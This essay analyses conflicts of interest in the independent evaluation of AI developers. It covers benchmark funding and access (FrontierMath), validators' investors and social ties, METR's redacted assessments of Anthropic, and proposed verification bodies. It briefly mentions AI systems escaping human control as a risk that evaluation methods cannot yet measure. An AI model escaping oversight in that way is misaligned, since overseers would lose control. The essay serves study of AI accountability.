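Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay investors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they were selling. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

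Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. The first compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, when the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The second study found that, within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with business. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

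Shopping around would inflate ratings even if every agency were honest. Suppose each agency has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a security a better rating than it deserves. If their mistakes are independent, a bank that asks three agencies has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one inflated rating. A developer could apply the same best-of-N selection to validators instead of variants, by commissioning private evaluations from three honest firms and publishing the most favourable one. Random assignment prevents this because the developer cannot compare verdicts.

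### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced its mathematics test FrontierMath without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the test's paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored below 2%. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong complained that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

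Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

OpenAI's access to the test problems was a bigger concern than its funding. A company can pay for a test without seeing the answers, just as students pay exam fees. Even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems, its staff could have used them to choose between variants of a model.

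Epoch AI later explained publicly that OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned, and set aside about 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. For Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems that OpenAI also funded, it held back 20. These held-out problems make it possible to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the ones its developer has seen. But the check is weak. For a model that scores 25%, the difference between its scores on 250 shared problems and 50 held-out ones has a standard error of

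√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) = 0.067,

so a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be chance.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result. This showed that Epoch AI was willing to publish an awkward result about a company that had funded its work. The lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

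### Investors, customers and donors

Arena and Artificial Analysis are businesses, so they have investors and customers to consider. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office led Arena's $100 million seed round in May 2025. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenAI and Mistral, and Lightspeed, another investor in the round, had recently led a funding round for Anthropic.

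An investor with stakes in several developers has no obvious reason to favor one of them. Arena's income from selling evaluations to the developers it ranks is more likely to cause bias. Arena could argue that its rankings would be worthless to customers if the public stopped trusting them. That does give it a reason to be impartial, but the credit rating agencies had the same reason and still issued biased ratings.

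Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to companies that want help choosing models, and private testing to companies that build or host them. Its founders have said that nobody pays to appear on the public site. Its early backers included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who joined Meta in 2025, so senior people at a developer may have a financial interest in a company that ranks that developer's models. Validators like this one could help readers by publishing how much of their revenue comes from each developer they test.

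METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, avoids most of these financial conflicts. It relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Some of its money comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. However, developers give it a lot of free tokens for testing and research. Free tokens create less of a conflict than a fee would, but a validator that relies on them would have to drop some expensive tests if a developer stopped supplying them.

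Social ties, as well as money, can bias a validator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Kalkar and colleagues describe the same problem across the field, where the few qualified evaluators often share networks and ideas with the developers' staff.

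These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded in May that a risk report Anthropic had published in February did not adequately support its own conclusion. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too few participants and poorly framed questions. But published criticism is only partial evidence of independence, because outsiders can't see what an evaluator decided to leave out.

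### What evaluators can see and publish

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside auditors may lack important records, while a company's own auditors have a conflict of interest. Companies have started to address this by giving outsiders some of the access that employees have. In October 2026, Anthropic began doing so for a team from METR. The team's six members can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic provides their computers and workspace but can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

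In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

Access had already helped METR when it reviewed the February report. It saw the list of survey questions, an internal review of the report, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. The survey would have been harder to judge from the public version alone.

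But access can also make an evaluator more cautious about what it publishes. From February to March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's relationships with the companies shaped the work. Companies could withdraw without METR announcing it, and METR set a high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims and avoided comparing the companies with one another.

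Letting a company withdraw silently once it sees that the findings will be bad is a form of selective reporting, because the published report will cover only companies that were content to stay. All four participants appeared in METR's report, but readers could not have known if a fifth had withdrawn. METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms, because the disclosure helps readers judge how much the report may have left out.

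### The redacted evidence on Anthropic's research

METR's most detailed work of this kind is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data from mid-August to late October, and METR also interviewed staff.

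METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks that software can grade. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that growth in training computation did not explain the speedup, and thought AI itself was probably the main cause.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted information. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

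Redaction can bring back selection even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose an evaluator sees ten measures of how much faster a company's research has become:

| | Speed-up on each measure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five measures that reveal little to rivals | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.64 |
| Five measures that reveal secret methods | 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.7 | 2.36 |
| All ten measures | | 2.00 |

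If the company redacts only its secret methods, readers will see an average speed-up of 1.64 instead of 2.00. Its most valuable secrets are likely to be the methods that helped most, so the average falls even though the company did not choose the measures by their values. Redactions could also make a company look worse, for instance by hiding evidence that its safeguards worked.

This problem affects the published evidence more than METR's verdict, because METR saw everything before reaching its conclusion. Readers can learn the overall result but can't check most of the reasoning behind it. That is a serious loss because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret the evidence, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves. Another researcher might have drawn a different conclusion from the same records.

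The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describe the speed-up from AI differently. In public, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

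The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, and the private version added that this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader would get a very different impression from "not yet by a factor of 2" than from "1.97, and possibly more". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. METR also thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

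Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a good reason, and not just a commercial one, because if AI research is accelerating dangerously fast, publishing the methods behind the acceleration could make the danger worse. An evaluator that insisted on publishing everything would probably get much less access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow its progress, but accepts the redactions if they were necessary to get the report.

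It is also unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress that would alarm regulators. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they do not seem to have been looking for one.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that trusted evaluators can achieve only so much, because nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence to improve the methods.

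A company can protect its secrets without making readers rely entirely on one evaluator. A second evaluator or a regulator could read the full report and state whether it supports the published conclusion. The company could agree to release the redacted figures after a year or two, when rivals would gain less from them. The evaluator could also report whether the hidden evidence made its estimate higher or lower than the public evidence alone would suggest. In the invented example, this would tell readers that the redacted measures suggested a larger speed-up, so they would not take 1.64 as the full answer.

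### Government testers and other arrangements

METR's work at Anthropic depends on an invitation. Governments and researchers have created or proposed several alternatives, which give developers different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Who selects the validator | Who pays | What it sees | What it publishes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, with free tokens from developers | Internal data, systems and staff | Its conclusions, with evidence subject to redaction | No official body |
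| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | Whatever developers agree to share | Results it chooses to release | Ministers and Parliament |
| US voluntary framework | The government | Taxpayers | Leading models up to 30 days before release | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU code of practice | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Enough access and information for the evaluation | Reports to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | The AI Office |
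| Independent verification organisations, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | A separate fund administrator | Developers, through a compulsory fund | Evidence listed in an approved plan | A public statement of scope, result and limitations | An oversight body |

Government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) don't need developers' money, and can handle secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that a private company could not. But the British institute has no general legal power to demand access to a model, so it too relies on developers' cooperation.

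Governments also have interests. In September 2025, the US government's CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The finding may well be right, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models to check it. Still, a government that wants its own country's companies to succeed has a reason to publish their failures less readily than their rivals'. A fixed rule on which results it will publish would make its choices easier to trust.

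Secrecy is a particular problem with the US framework. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government early access to the most capable models. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose the details. Security may justify hiding individual test questions, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know who chooses the tests or what happens when a model fails. Leading companies have also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues criticise this as self-regulation because the companies still choose the evaluators.

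The EU has stronger powers under Article 92 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also requires outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks. Developers are exempt if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

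Under the code, the developer normally appoints the evaluator, so it could still favour a lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat did. One difference is that the evaluator's report goes to the AI Office, which can order its own evaluation if something looks wrong. The threat of a second evaluation could work like a back-check if the AI Office uses its powers often enough for developers to take it seriously.

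### Independent verification organisations

Several US states have begun to regulate private evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues call these evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. They summarise the US measures as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
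| California SB 813 | Enacted | A state agency can designate IVOs, but developers do not have to use them |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | A pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Large developers must have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Proposed | A voluntary licence for IVOs that are independent of the AI industry |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed in Congress | Licensed IVOs would assess large developers every six months |

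Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law names no authority to designate them. Such a rule could exclude auditors that own shares in a developer while still letting the developer choose and pay its auditor. In Connecticut, companies that pass verification can use it as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives them a reason to seek verification, but also to prefer an independent verification organization that is easy to satisfy.

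These measures are mostly about safety, and none appears to require anyone to check the benchmark scores in a launch announcement. A developer could satisfy all of them and still publish only its most flattering results.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system that resembles the Gujarat reforms. A law would require developers to pay into a common fund. An independent administrator would then choose a qualified IVO for each job and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the evaluation found. Developers could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but they could not pick its replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, and an oversight body would inspect both randomly selected and high-risk evaluations.

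The proposal also includes a form of pre-registration. Before testing, the IVO would record its question, the version of the system, its methods and the evidence it needs. Its final report would separate the planned tests from any later exploration. If the developer refused to provide some of the evidence, an arbitrator would decide whether the developer had to hand it over. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding records.

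A tiered system of publication would protect developers' trade secrets. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a shorter statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and the limitations. This would be fairer than letting the developer decide what to redact, because an outside body would know what the public statement left out. But independent researchers still could not check most of the evidence.

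The precedents for a common fund offer limited reassurance. Listed American companies pay a compulsory fee to support the board that oversees their auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US considered forcing companies to change auditors regularly but did not do so. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users can post, but the board depends on Meta to top up the trust. A closer precedent is the fee that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the FDA's review of their products, because they cannot choose another regulator.

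The system would also need more evaluators than currently exist. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. If only two are qualified for a job and one has a conflict of interest, random assignment is impossible. Kalkar and colleagues suggest spending part of the fund on training and new entrants. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and so may have an interest in the field's growth, but the shortage they describe is real.

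Most of the other bodies in the proposal don't exist yet either, including the fund administrator and the organisations that would certify evaluators. A common fund for rerunning benchmarks would be a much easier first step, because the tests already exist and a second tester can check the results. The fund could assign each new model to one of several testers at random, pay a fixed price and have another tester repeat a fifth of the work.
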